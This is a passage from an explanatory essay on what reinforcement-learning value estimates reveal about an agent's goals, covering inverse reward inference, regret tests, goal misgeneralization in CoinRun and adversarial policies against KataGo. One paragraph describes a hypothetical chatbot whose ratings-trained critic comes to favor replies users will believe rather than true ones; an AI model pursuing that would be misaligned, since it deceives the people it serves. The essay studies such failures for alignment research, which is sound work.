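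In comments on the same essay, Demski responded to Byrnes's claim that the learned value function will differ from the reward function, which Byrnes called an alignment problem. Demski replied that nobody wants the two to be equal. In Demski's view, the value function should solve the Bellman equation for a given reward function and world model, and it is misaligned only to the extent that it doesn't. Byrnes answered that he had been vague about what his value function evaluates, and he described two extremes. If the planner simulates the whole future before using the value function, the value function should come to match the reward function. If the planner simulates nothing, the value function should forecast future reward under the current policy, which is the on-policy value.

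Demski objected even to the first extreme. A reward function gives a number for every moment, while a value function gives one number that should also cover whatever follows the imagined stretch, which introduces the slide. He added that an agent that could look up the true reward for every imagined moment could simply add the rewards and would not need a value function. Byrnes accepted the correction about sums, and his essay now compares the value function with "the (sum of the) reward function". But he kept his main point, that in a complicated world the agent can't look up future rewards, so it has to use its value function to choose between imagined futures. He described the value function as "kinda playing the role of a utility function (albeit messier)", while the reward function occasionally edits it from outside.

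Demski ended up thinking of Byrnes's value function as an expected utility, in the sense of the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. Their theory assigns a desirability to events as well as to complete outcomes. The desirability of an event is the average over the ways the world might go if it happened:

desirability of E = Σ over outcomes w of P(w | E) × U(w)

U(w) is how much the agent wants outcome w, and P(w | E) is how likely w is given E. When E is the event "I end up in this situation", P(w | E) depends on what the agent will do next.

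This seems to me the right way to settle the disagreement. 

Byrnes is right that the value estimate guides the agent's choices, and Demski is right that it isn't a pure measure of desire, because it combines probability (P) and utility (U).

*What Values May an AI Learn?* restates Byrnes's view more firmly, holding that the critic "determines the goals of the AI". Its example is a chatbot with three parts. One proposes a reply, another predicts how the user will respond, and the critic scores the proposal based on the second part's internal state. If the score is low, the chatbot tries another reply. The essay argues that a critic trained on human ratings might at first penalize replies that the model believes to be false. But training would favor a critic that penalizes replies the *user* believes to be false, because it would predict the ratings better. The chatbot would then look for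 replies that users will believe, whether or not they are true. In this case, inspecting the critic would reveal something about the chatbot's goal that its ordinary conversations might not. The essay adds that current language models don't work this way, since they have no separate critic.

How far the view holds depends on what the estimate does while the agent is acting:

| Design | What picks the action | Role of the value estimate during action |
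|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO agent, as in Crafter | The actor | None |
| Q-learning agent, such as Rainbow | The highest action value | Differences between moves decide the choice |
| SayCan | The product of relevance and chance of success | Measures what the robot can do, while the language model supplies what the user wants |
| Search guided by a critic, as in the game-playing program MuZero | A search through imagined moves | Helps rank the lines of play |
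| Byrnes's hypothetical AI | A planner | Ranks the plans, and keeps learning after deployment |

For the last two designs, a high value at the end of an imagined plan does give the agent a reason to follow that plan. But that value still combines how good an outcome would be with how likely the agent is to bring it about. Suppose a warehouse robot that plans by value earns 20 points for delivering a box from a high shelf and 10 for one from a low shelf. It drops 70% of the high boxes and 10% of the low ones, so the values are 6 and 9, and it goes to the low shelf. An observer might conclude that it prefers low boxes. If an engineer fixed the gripper so that it dropped only 5% of boxes from either shelf, the values would be 19 and 9.5, and the robot would switch to the high shelf with the same reward function.

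The mixture of goal and behavior forecast in a value estimate matters less when the planner looks further ahead. If the planner simulates each plan until the box is delivered, the world model accounts for dropped boxes, and the value function only has to estimate how much the delivery is worth. If it simulates only one step, the value function has to forecast everything after that, including the robot's own mistakes.

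That forecast may also be for the wrong agent. When developers train a critic on an actor playing alone and then add a search, as in Liu and colleagues' text-steering experiment, the critic scores each option by how the actor would continue without the search. The combined system may do better from the same position, so a low score could lead it to pass over a plan that it can now carry out.

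## What it takes to infer a goal from a value estimate

A value estimate depends on both what the environment rewards and what the agent tends to do. The Bellman equation specifies exactly how the two combine, so someone who knows the agent's policy and the environment's dynamics can work backwards from the value estimate to a reward function. That function is not necessarily the one the agent is pursuing.

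### Solving for the reward

Rearranging the Bellman equation for a fixed policy gives the implied reward:

r(s) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

For the agent that gets across each of the three stretches of thin ice half the time, an accurate critic outputs 1.01, 2.25 and 5 before the three crossings. At the start, the agent has a 50% chance of reaching a state with value 2.25 and a 50% chance of falling, after which the value is 0. The implied reward there is 1.01 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 2.25 ≈ 0, which is correct. An analyst who assumed that the agent always gets across would calculate 1.01 − 0.9 × 2.25, or about −1.01.

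| State | Value | Implied reward, using the true 50% success rate | Implied reward, assuming every crossing succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first crossing | 1.01 | 0 | −1.01 |
| Before the second crossing | 2.25 | 0 | −2.25 |
| Before the third crossing | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With the true success rate, the value in the last row is 5, half of the 10-point prize, because the agent completes the third crossing half the time. In the right-hand column, the analyst has mistaken the agent's clumsiness for a dislike of the first two crossings, stronger for the second. Misjudging the agent's policy leads to the same kind of error, because E[V(s′)] averages over the agent's moves as well as their outcomes.

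The critic's errors also produce false rewards. If it output 3.25 before the second crossing instead of 2.25, the calculation would give a reward of 1 there and a penalty of 0.45 at the start, though neither exists. The implied reward depends on differences between forecasts for neighboring states, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found these differences to be unreliable in language models.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) applies the same formula. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, and this method recovers values first and the reward last. For each recorded move, it takes the action value Q(s, a) and subtracts γ times the value of the state that actually followed. On the ice, the first crossing would give −1.01 whenever the agent got across and +1.01 whenever it fell. These average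 to 0 only if the recordings include the falls. The method clips extreme results, rescales them, and trains a network to match them, which pushes its output toward their average.

### The critic's reward and the actor's goal

The implied reward is the critic's model of the training reward, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent pursues that reward or any other goal. On the textbook's five-by-five grid, when the agent moves at random, square A has a value of 8.8 and the square it leads to has a value of −1.3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the implied reward for leaving A is 8.8 − 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 10. This is the correct reward, even though the agent isn't trying to reach any square.

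The same would happen with a capable agent that has learned the wrong goal. Suppose researchers froze the CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level and trained a new critic for it on levels with randomly placed coins. The agent would still run into some coins by accident, so an accurate critic would forecast reward just before those collisions. Solving for the reward from the critic's estimates would give 10 points for a coin and nothing for the wall, even though the agent would keep running to the wall.

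The calculation is still useful to someone who has an agent and its critic but no record of the training reward. It matters more for agents that choose actions by their estimated value, because such an agent would pursue a reward implied only by the critic's errors.

### What can be recovered from what

The Bellman equation relates the reward, dynamics, policy and values. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that, for a fixed policy and γ below 1, the mapping between rewards and action values is invertible. If the policy and dynamics are known, the reward for each action in each state determines the action values, and vice versa.

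The reward can also depend on how a move turns out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that action values determine such a reward function only up to changes that shift reward among a move's possible outcomes without changing the average. At the third crossing, the implied reward of 5 fits 10 points for getting across and none for falling, 5 points either way, or 20 points for getting across and −10 for falling. If thicker ice raised the success rate to 95%, the crossing would be worth 9.5, 5 and 18.5 under these reward functions, respectively.

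One can also solve for the dynamics. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) rearranges the Bellman equation for a deterministic environment, so that the value of the next state is (Q(s, a) − r(s, a)) / γ. If only one state has that value, the action must lead there. But in a maze with one goal, squares at the same distance from the goal have the same value, so several next states often remain possible.

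*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using agents trained on several goals, since two squares equally far from one goal may be at different distances from another. The method takes the agent's action values, policies and reward functions, and adjusts a model of the environment until the Bellman equation holds for every goal. The paper proves that in a finite environment without chance, values for a single goal are enough for almost every reward function. If moves have random outcomes, the general guarantee needs at least as many goals as states. Using more policies or discount factors with the same goal generally doesn't make up for missing goals.

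| Known | What one can work out | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, dynamics, policy | Values | None if γ is below 1 |
| Values, dynamics, policy | Reward | Only the average for each move, not how it varies with the outcome |
| Values, reward functions, policies | Dynamics | May need values for many goals |
| Dynamics, policy | Reward, by inverse reinforcement learning | Many reward functions fit |

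In one experiment, Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the fingertip of a simulated two-jointed arm to any of four positions. The agents' value estimates were rough, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the model of the arm's movement recovered from those estimates had an error of only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside the recovered model did almost as well as the best possible policy at reaching a target joint speed, although none of the original goals involved speed.

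They also trained two agents on a task with a car in a valley, one with goals about the car's position and the other with goals about its velocity. The dynamics models recovered from the two agents' values were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. So agents with very different goals can have values that contain nearly the same information about the world.

Letcher and colleagues could extract this information because they knew the reward functions. Their method requires action values, so it doesn't apply to a standard PPO critic. If both the reward and the dynamics are unknown, their effects can't be separated using the values alone. For example, values of 1.01, 2.25 and 5 fit a clumsy agent with a 10-point prize and a sure-footed agent that gets −1.01, −2.25 and 5 for the three crossings equally well.

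### Testing candidate goals

Inferring what the actor pursues requires looking at its choices. An analyst can list several candidate reward functions, freeze the policy, and run it in a chosen set of environments. Scoring the same episodes under each candidate gives the policy's value for that candidate. The regret is the gap between that value and the highest value any policy could achieve under the same candidate. Low regret means the agent's behavior serves that candidate well.

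Suppose the wall at the end of a CoinRun level is 30 steps away, and the agent always runs there. In a training level the coin is at the wall, and in a test level it is 10 steps from the start on a ledge that the agent runs past. Each candidate pays 10 points once, with γ = 0.99:

| Candidate reward | Agent's value and best value, training level | Agent's value and best value, test level | Regret in the test level |
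|---|---|---|---|
| Touching the coin | 7.5 and 7.5 | 0 and 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Reaching the wall | 7.5 and 7.5 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The test level rules out the coin as the agent's goal, but the last row shows that low regret is not enough to identify a goal, because every policy has zero regret if nothing earns a reward. A good candidate goal should also explain why the agent acted as it did rather than some other way.

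In their formal test, Langosco and colleagues use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate reward function from the agent's path through a grid. There is one candidate for each square the agent can reach. A common choice makes the probability of a path under a candidate proportional to e raised to the reward collected along it. If there are 100 possible paths and only one leads to the wall, a candidate that rewards nothing gives that path a probability of 1%. A candidate that awards 5 points for reaching the wall and nothing otherwise gives it e⁵ / (e⁵ + 99), or about 60%. Seeing the agent go to the wall would therefore favor the second candidate by 60 to 1.

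High regret is also ambiguous, because an agent may be pursuing a goal badly. The ice-crosser with a 50% success rate has a value of 1.0, against an optimal value of 8.1, so its regret for getting across is 7.1 even if it always tries to cross. One remedy is to compare it with the best policy for an agent with equally poor footing, which also has a value of 1.0, so the regret drops to zero. But the analyst then has to decide which failures come from the agent's limitations and which come from its choices, which is often unclear for a neural network.

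*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares the moves of OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B with the best moves for reaching a goal square. The model made a smaller share of best moves as the grids got larger and had more walls, although the instruction was the same.

The study also shows that regret can miss a preference for something other than the goal. In one grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of games. Both routes are optimal for reaching the goal, so a preference for the key adds nothing to the regret. In another grid, where taking the useless key was never necessary, the model took it in 17% of games, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward it. An analyst would find this tendency only by including keys among the candidate goals.

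### Why several goals can fit

Even a perfect measurement of regret leaves many candidate reward functions tied. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's regret, so a policy with zero regret under the original rewards also has zero regret under the doubled ones. This tie is harmless because both reward functions favor the same behavior everywhere.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only in some tasks. If every reward in Brown and Young's mazes were 0.2 higher, the agent would gain 0.1 points per move instead of losing 0.1, and it could collect 20 points by avoiding the object for all 200 moves.

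A less obvious tie comes from potential-based shaping, which adds an extra term to the reward for each step from s to s′:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. If Φ is 0 at the end of an episode, the discounted extra terms cancel over the whole episode except for −Φ at the starting state. So every policy's value at a state s falls by Φ(s), including the best policy's, and the regret is unchanged.

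Suppose the potential in the ice example equals the clumsy agent's own values, 1.01, 2.25 and 5. Under the new reward function, an agent earns 1.01, 2.25 and 5 points respectively for succeeding at the three crossings and loses the same amounts for falling. The clumsy agent's value is now 0 everywhere. An agent that never falls has a value of 7.1 at the start, so the gap between the two agents there is still 7.1. One critic could therefore output 0 everywhere and another 1.01, 2.25 and 5 for the same agent, under two reward functions that favor exactly the same behavior.

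A critic's values differ between these reward functions, so they can reveal more about the training reward than behavior can. The additional detail doesn't help much in finding a goal, though, because it makes no difference to which behavior is best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that action values determine the potential but advantages do not. An actor trained on accurate advantages would learn the same thing with or without the extra terms.

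Other ties exist only because the observer has not seen enough. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction from Amin and Singh (2016) between representational and experimental unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability covers cases like doubling the reward, which no experiment needs to resolve. Experimental unidentifiability means that two reward functions agree in the situations observed but would make different behavior optimal elsewhere, as with the coin and the wall.

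Brown and Young resolved ties of this second kind for more than a hundred agents by testing them on pairs of objects. For an agent trained to reach a red cross, "go to crosses", "go to red things" and "go to any object" all have zero regret in the training mazes. Their model gives each object a preference score, and the probability that an agent chooses object A over object B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. A difference of 2 therefore means an 88% chance of choosing A. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores too are only relative.

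The tests also showed that an analyst who draws candidate goals only from the latest training reward can miss part of what an agent has learned to pursue. Agents trained on one object and then on another often kept favoring features of the first, even when the second did not share them. Reversing the order of training could significantly change what an agent favored.

In principle, enough experiments can identify a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists the conditions for this. The agent must see everything relevant, act optimally for its goal and generalize perfectly, and the observer must be able to design the agent's environments. The paper describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

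### Values for more than one goal

A critic can also take the goal as an input and output a separate value for each goal. Whether these goal-conditioned values help depends on what the policy does when the goal changes. Suppose an agent is three moves from a cross and three from a ring, reaching either is worth 1 point, and γ is 0.9. If the agent fetches whichever object it is told to, its values for the cross and the ring are both 0.81, which shows only that it can fetch either. If it always goes for the cross, its values are 0.81 for the cross and 0 for the ring, which shows that it is heading for the cross. Letcher and colleagues point out that some methods train a single policy together with a critic that outputs that policy's value for every goal.

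*PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot-control model with a goal-conditioned value, where the goal is an instruction in ordinary language. One part of the network turns the camera images, the robot's joint positions and its planned movement into a list of numbers, without access to the instruction. Another part turns the instruction into a second list, and the dot product of the two lists is the score. Training raises the score when the movement and the instruction come from the same task and lowers it when they don't. It gives more weight to moments near the end of a demonstration, so a moment 100 steps before the end counts about 61% as much as the last one.

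Zhang and colleagues prove that, with ideal training, the score has this form:

score = log Q(s, a, instruction) + C(instruction)

Q is the discounted probability of completing the instruction if the demonstrator carries on, and C is a number that depends only on the instruction.

One test of the values used a recorded demonstration in which a robot puts two shoes in a box and closes the lid. The model had not trained on tasks from this set. The same movements were scored under the correct instruction and under one that asked for a soy sauce bottle and a green paper cup. With the correct instruction, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.57, with peaks when the robot grasped a shoe or put one in the box. With the wrong instruction, it stayed between 0.04 and 0.20 and drifted down near the end.

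This is a candidate comparison in which the candidates are instructions. The rise over time is better evidence than the gap between the two curves, since C can differ between instructions and shift a whole curve up or down. The test was fairly easy because the bottle and cup were not in the scene. A model that mostly checked whether the named objects were visible would also have scored the wrong instruction lower. Scoring a recording with shoes and a cup both in view would separate the two explanations. The result concerns the recorded movements, so it doesn't show which instruction the model would follow if it controlled the robot.

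### Searching for high regret

An analyst who tests candidate goals must choose environments to test them in. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use regret to choose training environments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In one of their games, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, meaning that it earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in most training levels. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy does badly on the intended goal, as when the cheese is elsewhere.

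Standard training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. If returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could therefore produce this mouse. The paper's first theorem generalizes this.

In minimax regret training, an adversary instead picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimize that worst-case regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will pick levels with the cheese far from the corner. By the second theorem, a policy within a small margin ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. An adversary that looked for low returns might pick unsolvable levels, but those have zero regret, so a regret-based adversary has no reason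 to pick them.

The experiments testing this used PPO agents in three grid games. Besides the game with cheese in the corner, one game put the cheese on a dish in most training levels and separated the two in test levels. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and only chests earned a reward. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to collect keys would waste time on spare ones.

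With a fixed mix of training levels, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and key games unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. For the dish game, about 1% was enough. The agents that learned the wrong goal had high returns in ordinary levels and scored well on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they had learned the proxy and were not simply incompetent. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer.

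The adversary needs an estimate of regret for every level it considers. The agent's current return is easy to measure by playing the level, but the best possible return is usually unknown. A general-purpose estimator replaces it with the highest return that the agent has ever achieved on that level:

estimated regret = highest return so far − average return of the current policy

Suppose the best possible return is 0.9, but the agent has never done better than 0.3 and gets 0.3 now. The true regret is 0.6 but the estimate is 0, so the adversary would skip a level where the agent could still improve a lot. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used a graph algorithm to compute the exact best return for each level. With these exact returns, training with their most flexible adversary, which also edits levels to make new ones, avoided goal misgeneralization in all three games even when only 0.001%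 of the original levels were distinguishing.

The general-purpose estimator failed in the key game. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels there, so an agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck, and the estimate of the best return stays too low. As a result, the adversary did not favor distinguishing levels, and the version that edits levels did worse than ordinary training on a fixed mix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to find the best return, or using a value network's predictions. But an on-policy critic forecasts the current agent's return, so if the agent has never learned to open the chests, its critic is likely to miss the same reward.

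## When a high or low value points to goal misgeneralization

Value estimates are easy to read, so it would be useful if an unusually high or low one could warn developers that an agent had learned the wrong goal. CoinRun is a good test because researchers already know that the agent runs past coins. Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's critic as well as its behavior.

### The critic in CoinRun

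In training, the agent played on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand wall, so the correct forecast is simple. It is the coin's 10 points, discounted for the remaining steps (γ was 0.999) and multiplied by the agent's chance of surviving them. For an agent that is certain to survive, this comes to 8.2 at 200 steps from the coin, 9.0 at 100 steps and 9.9 at ten. (The training code rescaled the rewards, so the critic's raw output is in different units.)

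Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's average value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else. Whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference at any stage.

They then changed the end wall so the agent could run through it. The agent reached this wall 114 times and ran through it every time. In the typical episode they plot, the value estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training.

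Ordinary levels don't show whether the agent is moving right or heading for the wall. The fact that it carries on through the wall helps to settle this, because an agent heading for the wall would have no reason to do so. Langosco and colleagues also conclude that the actor and the critic have learned different proxy goals, and that the critic's is the wall. They argue that if the actor had generalized consistently with the critic, the agent would have stayed at the wall or come back to it.

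### What attribution maps show

An earlier project analyzed the critic of another PPO agent, which was trained on the original version of CoinRun for about two billion steps and failed only about one level in 200. The researchers used attribution, which divides a network's output among the things that contributed to it. They set all the activity in a hidden layer to zero, gradually raised it to the level that a given picture produces, and added up how much each part of the layer changed the critic's forecast along the way.

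By this measure, coins usually raised the forecast and enemies usually lowered it. The method also revealed brief mistakes. In one case, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background raised the estimated chance of success from 95% to 98% for a single step, apparently because the network mistook it for a coin.

In the random-coin levels, the same agent ignored the coins and ran to the end unless it bumped into one on the way. This suggests that it did not want coins, although it could easily seem to.

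The training levels could not have revealed how the critic values the coin and the wall separately, because a coin and a long wall appeared together at the end of every level. Suppose the forecast should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. A critic can add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Its forecasts in training are the same either way, but the attributions would show the wall raising the forecast in the first case and lowering it in the second.

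In the random-coin levels, the same tools generally no longer measured a positive contribution from the coin. One of the researchers behind the tools raised several doubts about this comparison. The new levels came from a later version of the game with slightly different graphics, so the pictures were less familiar to the network than the experimenters had realized. The experimenters had also used the new levels both to choose which features to display and to measure their contributions, so a coin feature might still have contributed a little but not been displayed. If its contribution did shrink, that might be because the feature responded less to misplaced coins or because the forecast depended less on it. The researcher did not doubt the behavior, and agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

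Langosco and colleagues used a simpler kind of map for their own critic, which measures how much the forecast would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The maps could not reliably show whether an object raised or lowered the forecast, since even buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise it. They therefore looked only at the size of the effect. They also scaled each map by its own largest value, so a map shows what mattered most within one picture but not how much it mattered. They conclude that the wall seems more important to the critic than the coin, though the coin may still matter somewhat. The averages over 950 images are better evidence.

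### A goal or a forecast

A PPO agent doesn't choose its moves by comparing the critic's estimates, so a higher value before the wall doesn't imply that the agent should have stayed there. Suppose the value is 9.9 just before the wall and 7 beyond it. An agent that chose moves by value would compare 0.999 × 9.9 ≈ 9.9 for staying with 0.999 × 7 ≈ 7.0 for going through, and it would stay. The PPO agent's training, however, had reinforced only moves that led to the coin, and near the wall, moving right was usually one of them. The actor never learned to stop there because the episode ended at the coin. The critic's forecasts for the far side of the wall were also never tested in training, so both the actor and the critic were extrapolating.

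If the critic only forecasts reward, its high value at the wall means that 10 points are about to arrive, which was true in training. That doesn't imply that the agent should stay at the wall. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, the best agent likewise doesn't stay on the high-value stepping stone.

The fact that coins do not change the critic's estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a coin worth 10 points is on a ledge above the agent's usual route, and this agent runs past ledges. A perfect forecaster of the agent's behavior would estimate 0 with or without the coin, so its estimate would be as unaffected by the coin as that of a critic that cannot detect coins.

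Coins on the agent's route are another matter. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same failure, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that pays almost no attention to coins can therefore still run into more than half of them, and an accurate forecast should jump when one is straight ahead. The table uses made-up numbers for an agent that always runs right, in levels with one coin each:

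| What is in view | Accurate forecast for this agent | Forecast based on the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the level, coin on the route ten steps ahead | 9.9 | 6 |
| Middle of the level, coin on a ledge off the route | 0 | 6 |
| End wall with the coin next to it | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| End wall, coin left behind | 0 | 9.9 |

An average over many pictures with coins mixes the first two rows, so even an accurate critic could show a fairly small difference there. The last row is clearer because when the agent is at the wall and the coin isn't, the return is zero unless the agent turns back. Yet Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's output at the end of the level was about as high without a coin as with one. That forecast is wrong, probably because the critic relied on the wall, which had always come with a reward.

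It is still reasonable to call what the critic learned a "proxy goal" if someone plans to use the critic to choose actions, because a search guided by it might well keep the agent at the wall. In the agent that Langosco and colleagues tested, however, the wall was a cue for the critic's forecast, and the only goal the agent's behavior reveals is moving right.

### Whether the network registers the coin

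Later work raises the possibility that the network barely detects the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a CoinRun agent could hand control to an expert agent when it was unsure what to do, for example when no move had a high probability. It asked for help most often at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random moments worked considerably better than asking when unsure.

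To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the random-coin levels to choose, at each step, between the original agent's move and the expert's. The first controller saw the game picture. It chose the expert's move 11.4% of the time when a coin was in view and never when no coin was in view. The second saw only the original agent's internal features. It chose the expert's move 6.1% of the time with a coin in view and 13.4% of the time without one, mostly near ledges.

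Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because both controllers did extremely well. Many coins were on ledges, so asking for help near ledges was a good strategy, and the second controller could do well without detecting coins even if the features represented them. Training a small probe to detect the coin from those features would be a more direct test. If the suggestion is right, the critic may ignore coins because the information never reaches it. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, the actor and critic share most of one network, so the actor would lack that information too.

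The actor and critic also need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives some support for this, finding that actors and critics with separate networks specialize in extracting different types of information from the environment. In CoinRun, a critic has to estimate how much of the level is left, which is of little use for timing the next jump. A critic that relies on the wall and an actor that follows the rule "keep going right" may therefore differ because they have different tasks.

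### Comparing the estimate with what happens

A value estimate says more about goals when an observer also knows how much intended reward the agent goes on to collect, how much any policy could collect from the same state, and whether the agent is acting capably. These five cases have different explanations:

| Case | Estimate | Intended return collected | Best achievable return | Behavior | Likely explanation |
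|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent at the end wall, with a reachable coin behind it | High | None | High | Capable, aimed elsewhere | Wrong goal and a wrong forecast |
| Go program facing an opponent trained to beat it | High | Loses | A win | Strong, with one severe weakness | Capability failure and a wrong forecast |
| CoinRun agent running past a reachable coin, with a critic retrained on random-coin levels | Low | None | High | Capable, aimed elsewhere | Wrong goal and a correct forecast |
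| Crafter agent after its last achievement | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Capable | Little reward left |
| Maze agent whose object is walled off | Very low | Very low | Very low | Reveals little | Hopeless state |

The agent has the same wrong goal in both CoinRun rows, although the value estimate is high in one and low in the other. In both, the evidence for the wrong goal is that a capable agent leaves a reachable coin behind.

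A high estimate followed by a low return shows at most that the forecast was wrong, and one low return may not even show that. The ice-crosser that succeeds at 95% of crossings has a correct value of 6.9 but gets nothing in 14% of attempts. An observer has to average over many attempts before calling the forecast wrong.

A forecast that is wrong on average can still have a harmless cause, such as information that the critic lacks. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) shows this in CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The paper uses two versions with the same kind of observations and the same reward function, but gravity is 10 in one and 50 in the other. A critic shared between the versions learned a value for the starting state that lay between the two values learned by a critic with separate outputs for each version. The shared estimate was therefore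 too high for the high-gravity version. The error arose because the shared critic had no input identifying the version, and the agent could be trying just as hard to balance the pole in both.

A critic may also overestimate the return because the reward is out of reach or because the agent has lost its skill. If a level contained no coin, the CoinRun critic would presumably still output a high value at the wall, but no policy could have collected a reward. In a conference presentation, Langosco and colleagues compare the missed coins with a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's images. A critic that still predicted success there would be as wrong as it is at the empty wall, although the agent would not be pursuing a different goal.

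A low estimate is more informative when the agent is acting purposefully and the reward is within reach. If the estimate is accurate, the agent won't collect a reward that another policy could. The main alternative to goal misgeneralization is that the agent can't get the reward, as when a coin is on a ledge too high for it. Going for the coin may also be too risky for an agent that sometimes moves at random, like the one beside the cliff. Or the critic could be underestimating the value of an unfamiliar place, in which case the agent would collect the reward anyway.

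The size of the shortfall is a poor guide to how wrong the goal is. In Langosco and colleagues' version of the keys-and-chests game, the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Suppose the last chest is worth 1 point and is ten steps away, and the detour for spare keys adds 50 steps. With γ = 0.999, the chest's discounted value is 0.99 without the detour and 0.94 with it. The return barely changes, although the agent is plainly after keys. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory in the corner of the screen, and the same tendency then made it miss every remaining chest.

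The last two rows of the table give no evidence about the agent's goal. As the Crafter agent showed, values fall toward zero when the rewards run out. In a state where no policy can do well, values are low from the start. If walls sealed off the object in one of Brown and Young's mazes, every policy would have a value of −20, whether or not the agent wanted the object.

The estimate is also near zero for a Crafter agent that has unlocked every achievement except collecting a diamond, even though a better player could still collect one. Only the best achievable return differs between the two cases.

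### A Go program that is sure of winning

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network has one output that proposes moves and another, the value output, that estimates its chance of winning. A search uses both to choose a move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and its value output learned to predict who would win those games.

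The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move and was far stronger than any human player.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of each game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games it swung wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

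Like the CoinRun agent at the empty wall, KataGo assigns a high value and gets a bad result when a much better one was available. But the CoinRun agent reliably and competently moves right, so "move right" explains its behavior better than "get the coin". No alternative goal seems to explain KataGo's moves, since it plays superb Go except in one kind of position that it misjudges.

More search also helps KataGo. When it examined ten million positions per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 72%, though that figure comes from only 50 games. We would expect this if KataGo were trying to win and miscalculating. If it had the wrong goal, planning further ahead would give it no reason to return to the intended one, and might help it pursue the wrong one more effectively.

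Retraining is a less useful test because a small amount of extra training can correct a goal or supply a missing skill, and a quick recovery doesn't show which one the agent needed. KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions, and a later version won all 50 games in one test against the original adversary. Placing coins randomly in 2% of training levels also greatly reduced the CoinRun agent's failures.

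After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same improved version of KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defenses. One was nine rounds of alternately training KataGo and its attacker, and another was replacing its network with a different type. New adversaries beat all three defenses, mostly with rings again. One adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo even when it examined 65,536 positions per move. They conclude that these programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs easily learn to recognize. Because the weakness persisted through so much targeted training, it looks like a missing skill.

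KataGo's value output predicts the results of games against itself, and its 99% may have been a fair forecast of those games. An opponent with the same blind spot might never capture the ring. In that case, the estimate was wrong because KataGo faced a different opponent. One could test this by having KataGo play both sides from the same position many times and counting the wins.

### Checking an agent step by step

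These cases suggest an order in which to run checks on a real agent. Suppose developers have an agent trained on a CoinRun-like game, where the coin is worth 10 points and γ = 0.999. They also have its critic, and they want to know whether the agent's behavior on a new set of levels shows that it learned the wrong goal. The numbers below are invented.

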